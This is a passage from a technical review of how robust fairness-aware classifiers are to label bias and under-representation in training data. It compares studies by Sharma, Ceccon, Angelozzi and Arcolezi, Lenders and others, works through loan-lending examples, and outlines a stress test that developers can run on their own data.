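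The comparison also applies the same criteria to every method, whatever it was designed to do. GerryFair, for example, limits differences in false positive rates, which the equal-opportunity gap doesn't measure. This mismatch explains less of the prejudice remover's poor showing. That method is designed for demographic parity, yet its average gap in approval rates was larger than plain logistic regression's on both COMPAS (30.3 points against 20.6) and Adult (17.4 against 17.1). A smaller gap in approval rates is not always better, though, since even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 20 points on Adult.

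### Why equalized odds looked stable under label bias

Blum and Stangl proved that an equalized odds constraint can't recover the best classifier when labels are biased, but exponentiated gradient with that constraint looked stable under label bias. Both results can hold, because a method's error rate and fairness gap can change little even if it never finds that classifier.

The loan example with nu = 0.5 shows the difference, assuming the learner can identify members of B.

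| Classifier | True error rate | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 20% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
| Ordinary learner | 32% | 80% and 0% | 20% and 0% |
| Learner with equalized odds | 26% | 80% and 80% | 40% and 20% |

The constrained learner approves too many of A's defaulters, so it doesn't recover the best classifier. But it makes fewer errors than the ordinary learner, and its equal-opportunity gap is zero. Sharma and colleagues plotted the error rate against the equal-opportunity gap, so the unequal false positive rates would show up only as a moderate rise in errors. The plots in the thesis use equalized odds, a stricter test, and Sharma still describes exponentiated gradient as stable.

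Label bias also distorts B's measured false positive rate less in some of the real datasets than in the loan example. In Adult, so few women are positive that even with nu = 0.9, mislabelled women make up only about 10% of the women recorded as negative. If the classifier correctly identifies 53% of the truly positive women, as Ceccon and colleagues' logistic regression did on clean data, the measured false positive rate is at most about 5 points too high, so equalized odds has only a small false gap to correct.

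COMPAS is a harder test because, by Ceccon and colleagues' count, 48% of its Black defendants have the favourable label. With nu = 0.9, mislabelled people would therefore make up 45% of the Black defendants recorded as negative. The evidence for stability under label bias is less precise, because Sharma and colleagues report label bias only in plots and the averages in the tables cover only under-representation.

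### Was plain logistic regression stable?

The description of logistic regression as "relatively stable" fits its error rate, which varied by no more than 1.2 points on any dataset, but not its fairness. Its equal-opportunity gap varied by about 11 points on Adult, German Credit and the synthetic data. On Adult and German Credit, that variation was roughly as large as the average gap itself.

The error rate can hide this because it is calculated over everybody. High-income women make up less than 4% of the people in Adult. A model that rejected all of them would have a true positive rate of zero for women, but these mistakes would add less than 4 percentage points to its overall error rate.

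Ceccon and colleagues found that label bias greatly widened the gap on Adult. Sharma and colleagues' averages for logistic regression don't include label bias, so they can't contradict that result. This removes most of the conflict between the two experiments, but they also differ on under-representation. The gap hardly moved when Ceccon and colleagues removed women regardless of income. Sharma and colleagues removed high-income and low-income women at different rates in 90 of their 100 settings, which is probably why the gap varied widely in their experiment.

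COMPAS, whose results appear in the main text of the thesis, was the only dataset on which the gap stayed nearly constant, at 12.6 ± 2.4 points. The gap would have varied more if the model could identify Black defendants. With beta_pos = 0.1 and beta_neg = 1, for instance, such a model would predict that a Black defendant won't reoffend only if the chance of not reoffending was above 91%, while the threshold for white defendants stayed at 50%. The model probably had little information about race, which agrees with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that the proxies in COMPAS are weak.

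COMPAS is a poor dataset for telling robust methods from fragile ones by their fairness gaps. Because its proxies are weak, biased data can harm both groups and leave the gap almost unchanged, as happened in Ceccon and colleagues' experiment.

Adult and the synthetic data are better tests because bias clearly affected the plain model there. Exponentiated gradient reduced the standard deviation of the gap from 11.1 points to 0.8 on Adult, and from 10.7 to 1.1 on the synthetic data. These are the strongest results in the experiment, but they cover only under-representation.

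The choice of dataset also mattered in a separate comparison, *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023). Four of the classifiers tested did consistently well, but the best one varied between case studies. Sharma and colleagues cite this work as further evidence for reweighing and exponentiated gradient. The support is indirect, because the comparison tested errors in recorded group membership. A method that tolerates those errors may still fail when people are missing from the data or their labels are wrong.

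## Which design features go with robustness?

Reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient changed the least in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment can't show why, because the nine methods differ in many ways and three steady methods are too few to separate the possible causes. Five features could plausibly matter: weighting the training examples, making randomized decisions, the choice of fairness criterion, knowing how the bias arose, and practical details such as the base classifier and tuning.

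### Reweighting the training examples

All three steady methods change how much each training example counts, although two are pre-processing methods and one is in-processing. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest that reweighting may help with many kinds of biased data.

Their own results show that reweighting is neither sufficient nor necessary for a steady gap. Grid search trains on the same kind of weighted and relabelled examples as exponentiated gradient, yet its gap varied widely. Equalized-odds post-processing kept its gap fairly steady without weighting any examples.

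*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* provides outside support. It tested 14 classifiers on four datasets. The researchers flipped people's recorded sex at rates from 0.1 to 0.9, repeated each test ten times, and measured fairness using the true sex. Reweighing and exponentiated gradient were among the four classifiers that did consistently well.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. At a flip rate of 0.5, recorded sex is random, so reweighing gives every example a weight close to 1, and exponentiated gradient finds almost no gap to correct. Both methods then train a nearly ordinary model. If that model is fair, a model without useful information about sex must already have been roughly fair on that dataset. Adversarially reweighted learning, another of the four successful classifiers, did not use the sex attribute.

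The study's fairness measure can also hide problems because it averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% for women and 80% for men, and a false positive rate of 40% for women and 20% for men. The two gaps cancel out, so the model gets a perfect score even though it is much less accurate for women.

Some reweighting methods did badly in the same study. Distributionally robust optimization, which gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, had poor accuracy on two of the four datasets, and a version designed to tolerate noise had poor accuracy on all four. Label bias could make giving more weight to errors work even worse. In the loan example with nu = 0.5, a model that correctly approves B's good applicants disagrees with 120 of their recorded labels, and 80 of those labels are wrong. Giving these examples more weight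 would push the model towards the wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on photographs of faces, with label bias of 20% and 40%. One was FairBatch, which changes how often training draws examples from each group, with much the same effect as reweighting them. Zhang and colleagues' own method uses a small trusted dataset to weight each example individually. The table gives accuracy at 40% label bias, with the equal-opportunity gap in percentage points in brackets. The last column is for the version of their method that uses Wasserstein distance.

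| Dataset | Ordinary training | FairBatch | Weights guided by trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 77.0% (29.1) | 72.1% (29.4) | 78.7% (30.9) |
| LFW-A | 82.1% (19.2) | 78.0% (18.2) | 85.9% (5.2) |
| FairFace | 65.6% (40.2) | 62.9% (35.7) | 66.2% (35.0) |

FairBatch lowered accuracy on all three datasets and clearly narrowed the gap only on FairFace. The method with trusted data was more accurate, but it greatly narrowed the gap only on LFW-A. These results are averages of three runs.

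The evidence for reweighting is therefore correlational, with several exceptions. To isolate its effect, researchers could calculate one set of group cut-offs from biased data, then use it to weight the training examples for one model and to adjust the scores of another, unweighted model. If the weighted model's results changed less than the other's as the bias grew, the weighting itself would be the reason.

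### Do the three families differ?

Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a method's stage is a poor predictor of its robustness, since exponentiated gradient and grid search are both in-processing methods but differ in robustness. Two other comparisons favour post-processing.

*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 variants of 13 methods on three datasets. When the training data contained errors, pre- and in-processing methods often missed their fairness targets, while post-processing was more robust. Post-processing was also usually the fastest, but it gave developers less flexibility in balancing accuracy against fairness.

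In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight methods on artificial records designed to protect privacy. A program measures statistics of the real data, adds random noise so that no single person has much influence on them, and generates new records from the noisy statistics. They ran each test 20 times, using four datasets, three learners and 12 levels of privacy, and scored the models on data without privacy noise.

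The reject-option rule and equalized-odds post-processing gave the best results overall. For each test, Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared the best method from each family, using a score that combines predictive performance with the gap in true positive rates or approval rates. Post-processing beat pre-processing in 72.8% of comparisons and in-processing in 79.2%. Its average advantage was 0.020 over pre-processing and 0.029 over in-processing. For scale, closing a 10-point gap in a model with 80% accuracy improves this score by 0.017.

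This sizeable advantage may not carry over to label bias, because privacy noise isn't aimed at one group's favourable labels. The researchers also tuned the post-processing methods on held-out real records. Tuning on artificial records gave similar results, but those records didn't have the deliberately skewed label errors that distorted equalized-odds post-processing in the loan example.

Post-processing methods also differed from one another. In Angelozzi and Arcolezi's tests, calibrated equalized odds gave inconsistent results, while the reject-option rule was the most consistent method. But in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, the reject-option rule was unfair on all four datasets at every noise level.

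Differences in tuning data could explain part of this disagreement. The noisy-attribute study had only training and test sets, so the researchers probably tuned the rule on the training data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi set aside a fifth of their records for tuning. The studies also used different fairness measures, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi did not measure false positive rates.

A fair comparison of pre-, in- and post-processing would give every method the same fairness criterion, the same permitted gap and the same tuning records. Cruz and Hardt came close to this, but they did not add bias to the data.

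### Randomized decisions

Exponentiated gradient, which randomizes its decisions, was much steadier than grid search, which doesn't. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest that randomness may help when data is biased.

The loan example shows how it could. Suppose nu is rising, the model can't tell the groups apart, and measured false positive rates may differ by at most 10 points. The best rule's measured gap is

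0.6 × nu / (1 + nu)

which reaches 10 points at nu = 0.2. Beyond that, a method that must return one classifier within the limit ends up rejecting everybody, while a randomized method can still use the best rule for some decisions. At nu = 0.25, the measured gap is 12 points, so it can still approve 83% of good applicants. At nu = 0.5, it can approve half of them.

The deterministic method therefore jumps from approving every good applicant to approving none, while the randomized method changes gradually. The jump occurs because this example has only two types of applicant. If applicants' chances of repaying varied continuously, a deterministic method could move its cut-off a little at a time.

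The evidence for randomness comes from a single pair of methods, which also differ in how their penalties are set. They may also have had different fairness targets, because Sharma and colleagues list exponentiated gradient, but not grid search, among the methods optimized for equalized odds.

Other methods don't fit the pattern of randomized decisions going with robustness. Reweighing and adaptive reweighing make deterministic decisions and were steady, while calibrated equalized odds randomizes and was unsteady. In the noisy-attribute study, grid search was among the methods that tended to stay close to equalized odds at every noise level.

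Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found exponentiated gradient more useful than grid search, which was often no better than using no fairness method. They tried grids of 10 to 50 points, and the size made little difference to the overall result. But equalized odds needs a two-dimensional grid, and 50 points is only about seven in each direction, so a coarse search could still partly explain grid search's poor results.

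A direct test would take little work. Researchers could keep all the classifiers that exponentiated gradient produces, then compare choosing among them at random with always using the best one. They could also randomize among grid search's classifiers. If randomness matters, the randomized version of each method should be steadier.

### The fairness criterion

The strongest reasons to expect the choice of fairness criterion to affect robustness come from theory, where equalized odds fails to recover from label bias and demographic parity fails when positive examples are missing. Liao and Naghizadeh also provide some controlled evidence by testing several criteria under the same label bias.

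The fairness criterion a method targets explains little of the difference between methods in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. Of the four methods they describe as optimized for equalized odds, exponentiated gradient was steady but calibrated equalized odds was not. Reweighing and the prejudice remover both push towards demographic parity, yet only reweighing was steady.

The noisy-attribute study supports the same conclusion. It used equalized odds as the target for both the standard and the noise-tolerant fairness methods, but the results still varied greatly.

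Whether a fairness method appears to work can also depend on the metric. On average across Angelozzi and Arcolezi's tests, fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups in true positive rates by 11.9 percentage points and in approval rates by 8.8 points, but widened the gap in accuracy by 2.0 points.

According to a paper in Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), efforts to reduce unfairness often ignore the type of bias in the data. The paper introduces Bias on Demand, a program that generates artificial datasets with chosen biases.

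Angelozzi and Arcolezi used this program to create six datasets, some with bias in the label, some with bias in a feature, and one with an under-represented group. The reject-option rule brought gaps close to zero for every type of bias, usually with a moderate loss of accuracy. Results for reweighing and exponentiated gradient depended more on the type of bias and the learner. However, the researchers split each biased dataset into training, tuning and test sets, so the test set had the same bias, and a small gap on it doesn't show that a method recovered the right decisions.

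The missing experiment is to run exponentiated gradient with demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds in turn, under each kind of bias, and score it on untouched data. Sharma and colleagues have published their code, so this would mostly require more computing time. If the theory holds on real data, equal opportunity should do well under both kinds of bias.

### Knowing how the bias arose

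*ProbLog4Fairness* relies on the developer's account of how the labels became biased, rather than imposing parity. A neural network estimates each person's chance of having a truly favourable label, and a short program converts that estimate into the chance of a favourable record. For a member of B with an 80% chance of repaying, nu = 0.3 gives a 56% chance of being recorded as a repayer. Training compares the 56% with the records, so the network can learn the 80%.

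On artificial data, *ProbLog4Fairness* was given the correct bias rate and came close to a network trained on correct labels. When the groups truly differed, it removed only the part of the difference that came from biased labels, while two methods that enforce parity removed all of it.

These methods did not receive the same information, since the parity methods did not use the bias rate. A test that fixed the true rate at 0.3 and varied only the rate the developer assumed provides better evidence. Results were best when the assumed rate was also 0.3, and small errors in it did little harm.

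The loan example shows why. The next table gives the minimum probability of repayment that a member of B needs to get a loan when the true value of nu is 0.3.

| Assumed nu | Approval threshold for B |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 71% |
| 0.2 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 29% |

An error of 0.1 in the assumed rate moves the threshold by about 7 points. Any guess between zero and twice the true rate brings the threshold closer to 50% than ignoring the bias would. But if the labels are correct, every guess above zero moves it further from 50%.

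A developer could also be wrong about the kind of bias. Suppose half of B's repayers are missing, but the developer assumes that half are mislabelled. The threshold becomes 40%, which is still closer to the correct 50% than the 67% an ordinary learner would use. A useful experiment would pair each true type of bias with each assumed type. The test with the wrong rate is controlled, but it covers only artificial data whose bias has the form the program is designed for.

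The method did less well on real data. On the labels from annotators primed against boys, it still beat the competing fairness methods but didn't get as close to a network trained on correct labels. The researchers suspect that the data contains other biases that they did not model. A simpler program, which assumed that nobody had a wrongly favourable label, worked better. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had actually failed the course, too few to estimate reliably how often annotators wrongly predicted a pass.

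In a test on celebrity photographs, models had to recognize whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Errors in the original labels were related to smiling, high cheekbones and blurry pictures. Accounting for all three together worked much better than accounting for just one, so a developer who models only the most obvious source of bias may leave much of the damage uncorrected.

The bias rate has to come from outside knowledge or from a sample with both biased and correct labels. The researchers warn against learning it together with the classifier, because biased records alone aren't enough to determine both.

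Zhang and colleagues tested predictions from CLIP, a model trained on other images and text, as a substitute for trusted data with correct labels. On LFW-A with 40% label bias, the equal-opportunity gap was 9.5 points with CLIP, 5.2 with trusted data and 19.2 with ordinary training. The CLIP result had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs, so it is uncertain how much larger the gap is when CLIP replaces trusted data.

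### The base classifier, tuning and data preparation

Islam and colleagues paired pre- and post-processing methods with five kinds of model. The pre-processing results varied noticeably with the model, which makes sense because different models can respond differently to the same changes in the data. Post-processing was not sensitive to the choice of model.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi found the same broad ranking of families with logistic regression and with two learners that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. The size of the improvement depended on the learner. On the Adult dataset, some fairness methods seemed to make logistic regression much less accurate, partly because the ordinary model predicted too few high incomes. The loss mostly disappeared when the researchers used the F1 score instead of accuracy.

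The type of neural network also affected accuracy and fairness in a test by Zhang and colleagues with 40% label bias. With one version of their method, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 82.0% and an equal-opportunity gap of 0.2 points, and DenseNet-121 had 84.1% and 0.1 points. ViT-B/16 was the most accurate, at 86.7%, but also the least fair, with a gap of 7.9 points. It may have been better at recognizing the group and so at learning the group's wrong labels, but the experiment didn't test this.

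Adjusting the fairness methods' settings had less effect. In the noisy-attribute study, changing the permitted fairness gap from 0.01 to 0.20 did not meaningfully improve the stability of exponentiated gradient or grid search. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tried 25 combinations of other settings for each method and saw only modest changes. The choice of tuning data seems to matter more, because biased validation labels caused so much harm in the mammography experiment.

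The evidence on data preparation is mostly indirect. Sharma and colleagues attribute some poor results to it, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi think it explains why the disparate impact remover, a pre-processing method that changes the features, achieved so little. Neither team tested this by preparing the same data in several ways.

Data preparation also complicates comparisons between studies, even when they use the same dataset. Angelozzi and Arcolezi removed capital gains and losses from Adult, grouped ages into five-year bands, and replaced countries with continents, partly so that their data generator could handle the dataset. These changes may remove information about income and weaken proxies for sex. Weaker proxies reduce the harm that label bias does to one group, so a method could look more robust on this version of Adult only because of how the researchers prepared the data. To measure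 this effect, an experiment would need to prepare each dataset in several ways, add the same bias to every version, and test each method with several learners.

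## Do these results carry over to deployed systems?

In an injection experiment, researchers know what bias the training data contains because they added it themselves. A lender or employer usually doesn't know what kind of bias is in its records, or how much. Real bias also violates several assumptions of the beta and nu model, so the methods that do best in an experiment may not do best in a deployed system.

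### The reference data has biases of its own

Injection experiments treat the original dataset as correct. But Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) point out in *No evaluation without fair representation* that the three most popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, have all drawn serious criticism. Of the nine earlier comparisons of fairness methods they list, only two avoided all three datasets.

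Bias already in the data adds to whatever the researchers inject. If 30% of B's true positives already have the wrong label and the researchers flip half of the rest, the real value of nu is 0.65, not 0.5. The test set still has the original wrong labels, so a method that classified everyone correctly would be marked wrong on those cases.

Legast and colleagues therefore inject bias into datasets where the groups' outcomes are already close. In their two sets of online-course records, the pass rates of men and women differ by less than 3 percentage points. They accept that this data may already be biased, but argue that comparing it with a version with added bias is still informative. But methods that push groups towards equal outcomes have an advantage when the groups really are equal, so such data can't show what those methods do when the groups differ.

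### Real labelling errors depend on the person

Lenders and Calders built the dataset of 856 school students that several later studies use (*Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, 2023). *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes how they collected biased labels to compare with the students' actual exam results. Each participant saw profiles of eight students, ranked them by expected performance and guessed their grades. Some participants first saw examples or statistics suggesting that boys do worse at school. For the main version of the biased labels, the researchers labelled the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as failing and the two highest-ranked as passing, and kept the actual results for the other four.

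| Labelling error | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam, labelled as failing | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Failed the exam, labelled as passing | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

For boys, nu is about 0.3. But the injection model assumes that every other label is correct, and here both groups have label errors in both directions.

The errors were also unevenly spread among the boys. Of the 184 boys who studied for less than two hours, 66 (36%) passed the exam but were labelled as failing, compared with 16% of the other 244 boys. Some of the bias against boys came indirectly from bias against heavy drinkers, most of whom were boys. Among heavy drinkers, the share wrongly labelled as failing was slightly higher for girls (37%) than for boys (34%). Raising every boy's score would help boys who didn't need it and miss the girls who had been marked down for drinking.

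Errors like these also undermine the case for repairing decisions with a separate cut-off for group B, which assumes that the bias doesn't change the ranking within the group. If labellers mark down people who study little, the learner ranks those people too low within their own group, and moving the group's cut-off can't correct their order.

Researchers can inject bias that depends on the person. Legast and colleagues subtract a penalty from the disadvantaged group's scores before applying the pass mark. If grades run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, a bias of 0.2 takes two points off every boy's grade, so apart from some added noise, boys who scored 10 or 11 fail and those who scored 12 or more still pass. With nu = 0.2 instead, a boy with full marks would be as likely to fail as a boy with 10.

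They also removed people in three ways: at random, by dropping more of the disadvantaged group's low scorers, and by dropping that group's positives together with the advantaged group's negatives. They tested eight pre- and post-processing methods and found that performance differed clearly by type of bias. So even among injection experiments, a ranking found with one type of bias may not hold for another.

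### Decisions shape the next dataset

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it uses the best rule in the loan example, which approves 200 of B's 400 applicants, its new records will contain 160 of B's 200 repayers and 40 of its 200 defaulters. These counts match beta_pos = 0.8 and beta_neg = 0.2, but in both groups the missing people are the applicants the rule rejected rather than a random sample, so the next model's training data has no outcomes for anyone like them.

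Fairness can also change after launch. Narla describes a credit model that passes its audit and is later retrained. Its accuracy then holds steady while the gap in approval rates widens, and nobody notices because nobody is measuring the gap. Narla's monitor adds up how far the gap exceeds 0.11 in each period and raises an alert when the total passes 0.1, so a steady gap of 0.15 would trigger an alert in the third period. The monitor doesn't need outcome data, but it can't show whether a gap comes from bias.

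### Many groups, or no group data at all

Most injection experiments compare two groups, but people belong to several groups at once. Defrance and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to predict who has public health insurance, then measured how far each group's average score was from the overall average. The largest relative difference was 4.6% with only two groups, 17% when they checked each attribute separately, and 48% when they checked combinations of attributes. Some combinations contain few people, so part of that increase may be due to chance.

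Many organizations don't record the protected attribute, or can't use it when making decisions. This rules out most post-processing. Reweighing and exponentiated gradient need the attribute only during training, which is a practical advantage that the stability results don't measure.

### Is it bias or a real difference?

Baumann gives the example of a bank whose records show different repayment rates for men and women. The gap could be a real difference in creditworthiness or an error in measuring it, and the bank can't observe the true value.

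Collecting more records in the same way would not help. In the loan example, either correct labels or nu = 0.5 could explain the recorded repayment rate for every kind of applicant in B.

The data can rule out some high values of nu. If labels flip at random, no subgroup of B can have a recorded repayment rate above 1 − nu. A subgroup with a rate of 40% therefore limits nu to at most 0.6, and one with a rate of 90% would limit it to at most 0.1. But this limit doesn't hold if labellers label the strongest candidates correctly and mark down only the rest.

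The remaining uncertainty can be large. Suppose a finished model approves 80 of B's 100 recorded repayers and 120 of its 300 recorded defaulters. The next table shows the model's actual false positive rate for B under different values of nu.

| Assumed nu | Real defaulters in B | Approved by the model | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 267 | 93 | 35% |
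| 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 150 | 0 | 0% |

If A's false positive rate is 20%, the model could be too lenient with B's defaulters, equally strict with both groups' defaulters, or much stricter with B's.

Evidence from tools in use has the same limitation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports on a study of hiring algorithms by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, which found that more than a quarter of applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny. This is strong evidence of disparities in practice, but unequal selection rates alone can't show how much of the disparity comes from biased training data.

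### Testing methods against actual exam results

The school dataset makes it possible to train on biased human judgements and test on something better. Lenders reports tests of massaging, exponentiated gradient, situation testing and the meta-fair classifier. Situation testing looks for people whose label differs from the labels of similar people in the other group, and the meta-fair classifier maximizes accuracy under a fairness constraint. All the in-processing methods aimed for demographic parity. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation and combined every method except the meta-fair classifier with three learners.

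Massaging and exponentiated gradient looked good on the biased labels. On the actual exam results, they narrowed the gap in pass rates between boys and girls, but Lenders reports that they reduced accuracy. They passed similar shares of each group, but not necessarily the right students. Lenders also reports that the classifier with no correction did worst on both accuracy and fairness, which is not fully consistent with the reported loss of accuracy. Situation testing was more promising, particularly with logistic regression. The meta-fair classifier had acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap.

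Exponentiated gradient had the best overall record in the injection results, so its result here is a reason for caution about them. In theory, demographic parity should cope with label bias when base rates are equal, and here they nearly are, at 84% for girls and 81% for boys. Exponentiated gradient may not have done better because the errors occur in both groups and depend on study habits. But each test fold has only about 86 students, and the method's results also varied with the learner, so this is weak evidence against it.

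Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods on this data, using five random splits, and found that the methods that appeared better did worse on the actual results. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the actual results. This supports using untouched test data in injection experiments, but it doesn't confirm the rankings those experiments produced.

Defrance and colleagues' results on census data show how much a ranking of methods can depend on the setup. On the health-insurance task, exponentiated gradient's accuracy was never above 72.3%, compared with 78.8% for the plain network. The prejudice remover, one of the least steady methods in the injection experiment, reached 78.9% when there were only two groups. They added no bias to this data and used different software, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. But a developer can't assume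 that exponentiated gradient will reduce accuracy as little as it did for Sharma and colleagues.

### Evidence from fictitious job applicants

In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for a protected attribute, so any systematic difference in responses measures discrimination. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used an earlier audit of age discrimination that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants (about 30) and 14% of the older ones (about 50 or 65).

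The researchers trained models to predict callbacks and tested a common pre-processing step that deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. Blum and Stangl's reweighting also gives the two groups the same ratio of positives to negatives.

To get better labels for testing, they estimated how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on age. They trained a random forest and took the difference between its predictions for the applicant's actual age group and for the other one. They then moved callbacks from younger applicants to older ones, choosing cases where age seemed to have decided the outcome, until the callback rates were equal. Each model had to select 16% of applicants.

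The table gives the random forests' false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones. A positive number means the model favours younger applicants.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 |
| Equalized base rates | Original | −3.1 |
| Equalized base rates | Repaired | +4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 |

Equalizing base rates seemed to have overcorrected and favoured older applicants when measured on the original labels, but the same model still favoured younger applicants on the repaired labels. With a neural network, that gap was 9.5 points. The reversal makes sense because an older applicant whom employers wrongly turned down counts as a false positive on the original labels if the model selects them.

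When the researchers resampled the data to double the discrimination, the random forest's gap after equalizing was −3.8 points on the original labels and +13.3 on the repaired ones. In another test, they made 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones speak Spanish, a skill that employers rewarded. The neural network's gap was then −11 points on the original labels and +27 on the repaired ones. This last result is harder to interpret because, if the repair still makes callback rates equal, it treats an advantage from a useful skill as discrimination.

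Assuming equal callback rates is justified for randomized résumés, but not for ordinary hiring data. But randomization doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong, so the repaired labels are still estimates. The model trained on repaired labels also had an advantage, because the same procedure produced its test labels. Because the résumés were designed to be comparable, there was little to predict, and the models scored just under 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

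The study shows that equalizing base rates can appear to have worked when it hasn't. It doesn't test the stability ranking, because it leaves out exponentiated gradient, the usual form of reweighing and all post-processing methods. Sharma and colleagues tested nine methods, and no study described here has run all nine on real biased labels and scored them against better labels. The ranking is therefore untested under those conditions.

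### What can a developer measure?

Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measures of under-representation, label bias and proxies that can be computed from the dataset alone. Proxy strength is the easiest to interpret, because when proxies are strong, wrong labels for one group are likely to harm mainly that group.

A measure of label bias is less conclusive because, without outside information, it relies on an assumption about what correct labels would look like. Ceccon and colleagues describe the profile as preliminary and a proof of concept. It can help a developer decide where to look, but a good profile doesn't show that the labels are right.

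*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that someone handling a complaint about a single decision could use. It searches for a few training labels that, if flipped, would change the model's prediction for that person. There are about 10³³ ways to flip ten labels out of 10,000, too many to try, so the method ranks labels by their estimated influence and retrains the model after flipping the top ones. If the prediction changes, it depended on those labels, but somebody still has to check whether they were wrong.

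A small, carefully labelled evaluation set is more useful than either tool. Suppose experts can recheck old labels, as radiologists can with X-rays. If they recheck 100 random cases from B's 300 recorded negatives and find that 33 are really positive, about 100 of the 300 are wrong. B also has 100 recorded positives, so nu is about 0.5. Allowing for sampling error, it is probably between 0.42 and 0.56, compared with a range of 0 to 0.6 before the checks.

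Rechecking doesn't work if the outcome never happened. For hiring, HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports a suggestion to advance a small random sample of the candidates the algorithm would have rejected, then track how they perform. If they do as well as the others, the tool is screening out good people. A bank could do the same with small loans. This costs money, and it isn't acceptable where a wrong decision could put someone in danger. The performance ratings must also be fair, or the new labels will repeat the old bias.

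### A stress test in outline

A developer can use the same injection procedure to test candidate methods on their own data. The procedure can only add bias, so the test starts with the cleanest data available. A bank with nothing cleaner than its ordinary records can see how the methods perform as bias is added, but must assume that the trend reverses as bias is removed. Akpinar and colleagues say that insights about real data depend on this kind of extrapolation, and they leave a thorough check of it for future work.

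The steps are:

1. Set aside an evaluation set, with the best labels available.
2. Choose a plausible range for beta_pos, beta_neg and nu.
3. Add each amount of bias to the training and tuning data, but not to the evaluation set.
4. Train a plain model and each candidate method at every setting, and repeat with different random draws.
5. Record each group's true positive rate, false positive rate and approval rate, along with the overall error rate. Include a classifier that gives everybody the same answer for comparison.
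6. Repeat the test with errors concentrated on borderline cases, or on people who fit a stereotype, and with some errors in group A.

The range should come from outside evidence. Suppose the bank's log lists 400 applicants from B, but its records hold outcomes for only 300, of whom 100 repaid. If the 100 missing people would all have repaid, beta_pos is 0.5 and beta_neg is 1. If they would all have defaulted, beta_pos is 1 and beta_neg is 0.67. If half would have repaid, beta_pos is 0.67 and beta_neg is 0.8. These three settings cover the range better than the full grid of 100 combinations, many of which don't fit the head count.

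Audit studies can suggest values for nu. In the hiring data, if employers treated younger applicants correctly and overlooked older ones, nu is about 0.25. If they also called back too many younger applicants, as the repair method assumes, nu is about 0.1. For the oldest applicants, whose callback rate was 35% below that of the youngest, nu could be as high as 0.35. A cautious employer might test values from 0 to 0.4.

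The next table compares a plain model with Kamiran and Calders' reweighing on the loan example. The results are for the ideal case, with unlimited data and a learner that can identify members of B.

| nu | Plain: true positive rate in B | Plain: error rate | Reweighing: true positive rate in B | Reweighing: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
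| 0.4 | 0% | 32% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 32% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 32% | 0% | 32% |

If nu is unlikely to exceed 0.25, the plain model is good enough and reweighing adds nothing, but if nu could be 0.5, the plain model is unsafe. The failure at 0.8 matters only if that much bias is plausible. An average over all five rows would hide these differences, so the developer should look at the worst result within the plausible range.

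From nu = 0.4 to 0.8, the plain model's results don't change, because it rejects everyone in B. If the bank's original records already had that much bias, a stress test that added more would make this model look robust.

The table also assumes that the groups have equal base rates. If B really repays less often, reweighing can make decisions worse even at nu = 0, so the developer should measure how much worse each method makes decisions on the data before adding any bias. This is the harm from using the method if the records are correct, and it has to be weighed against the harm the stress test shows from not using it if they are wrong. That requires a judgement about how likely the bias is.

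The developer should decide what counts as a failure before testing, and the evaluation set must be large enough to detect it. With 100 truly positive members of B, a true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a 5-point drop could easily be due to chance.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to try to correct them. Ceccon and colleagues criticise the Act and related standards for not defining how to do this. They also note that influential rules focus on representation, although in their experiments wrong labels did far more harm than people missing from the data. A provider could therefore collect a well-balanced dataset whose labels are still wrong.

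These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### The case for injection studies

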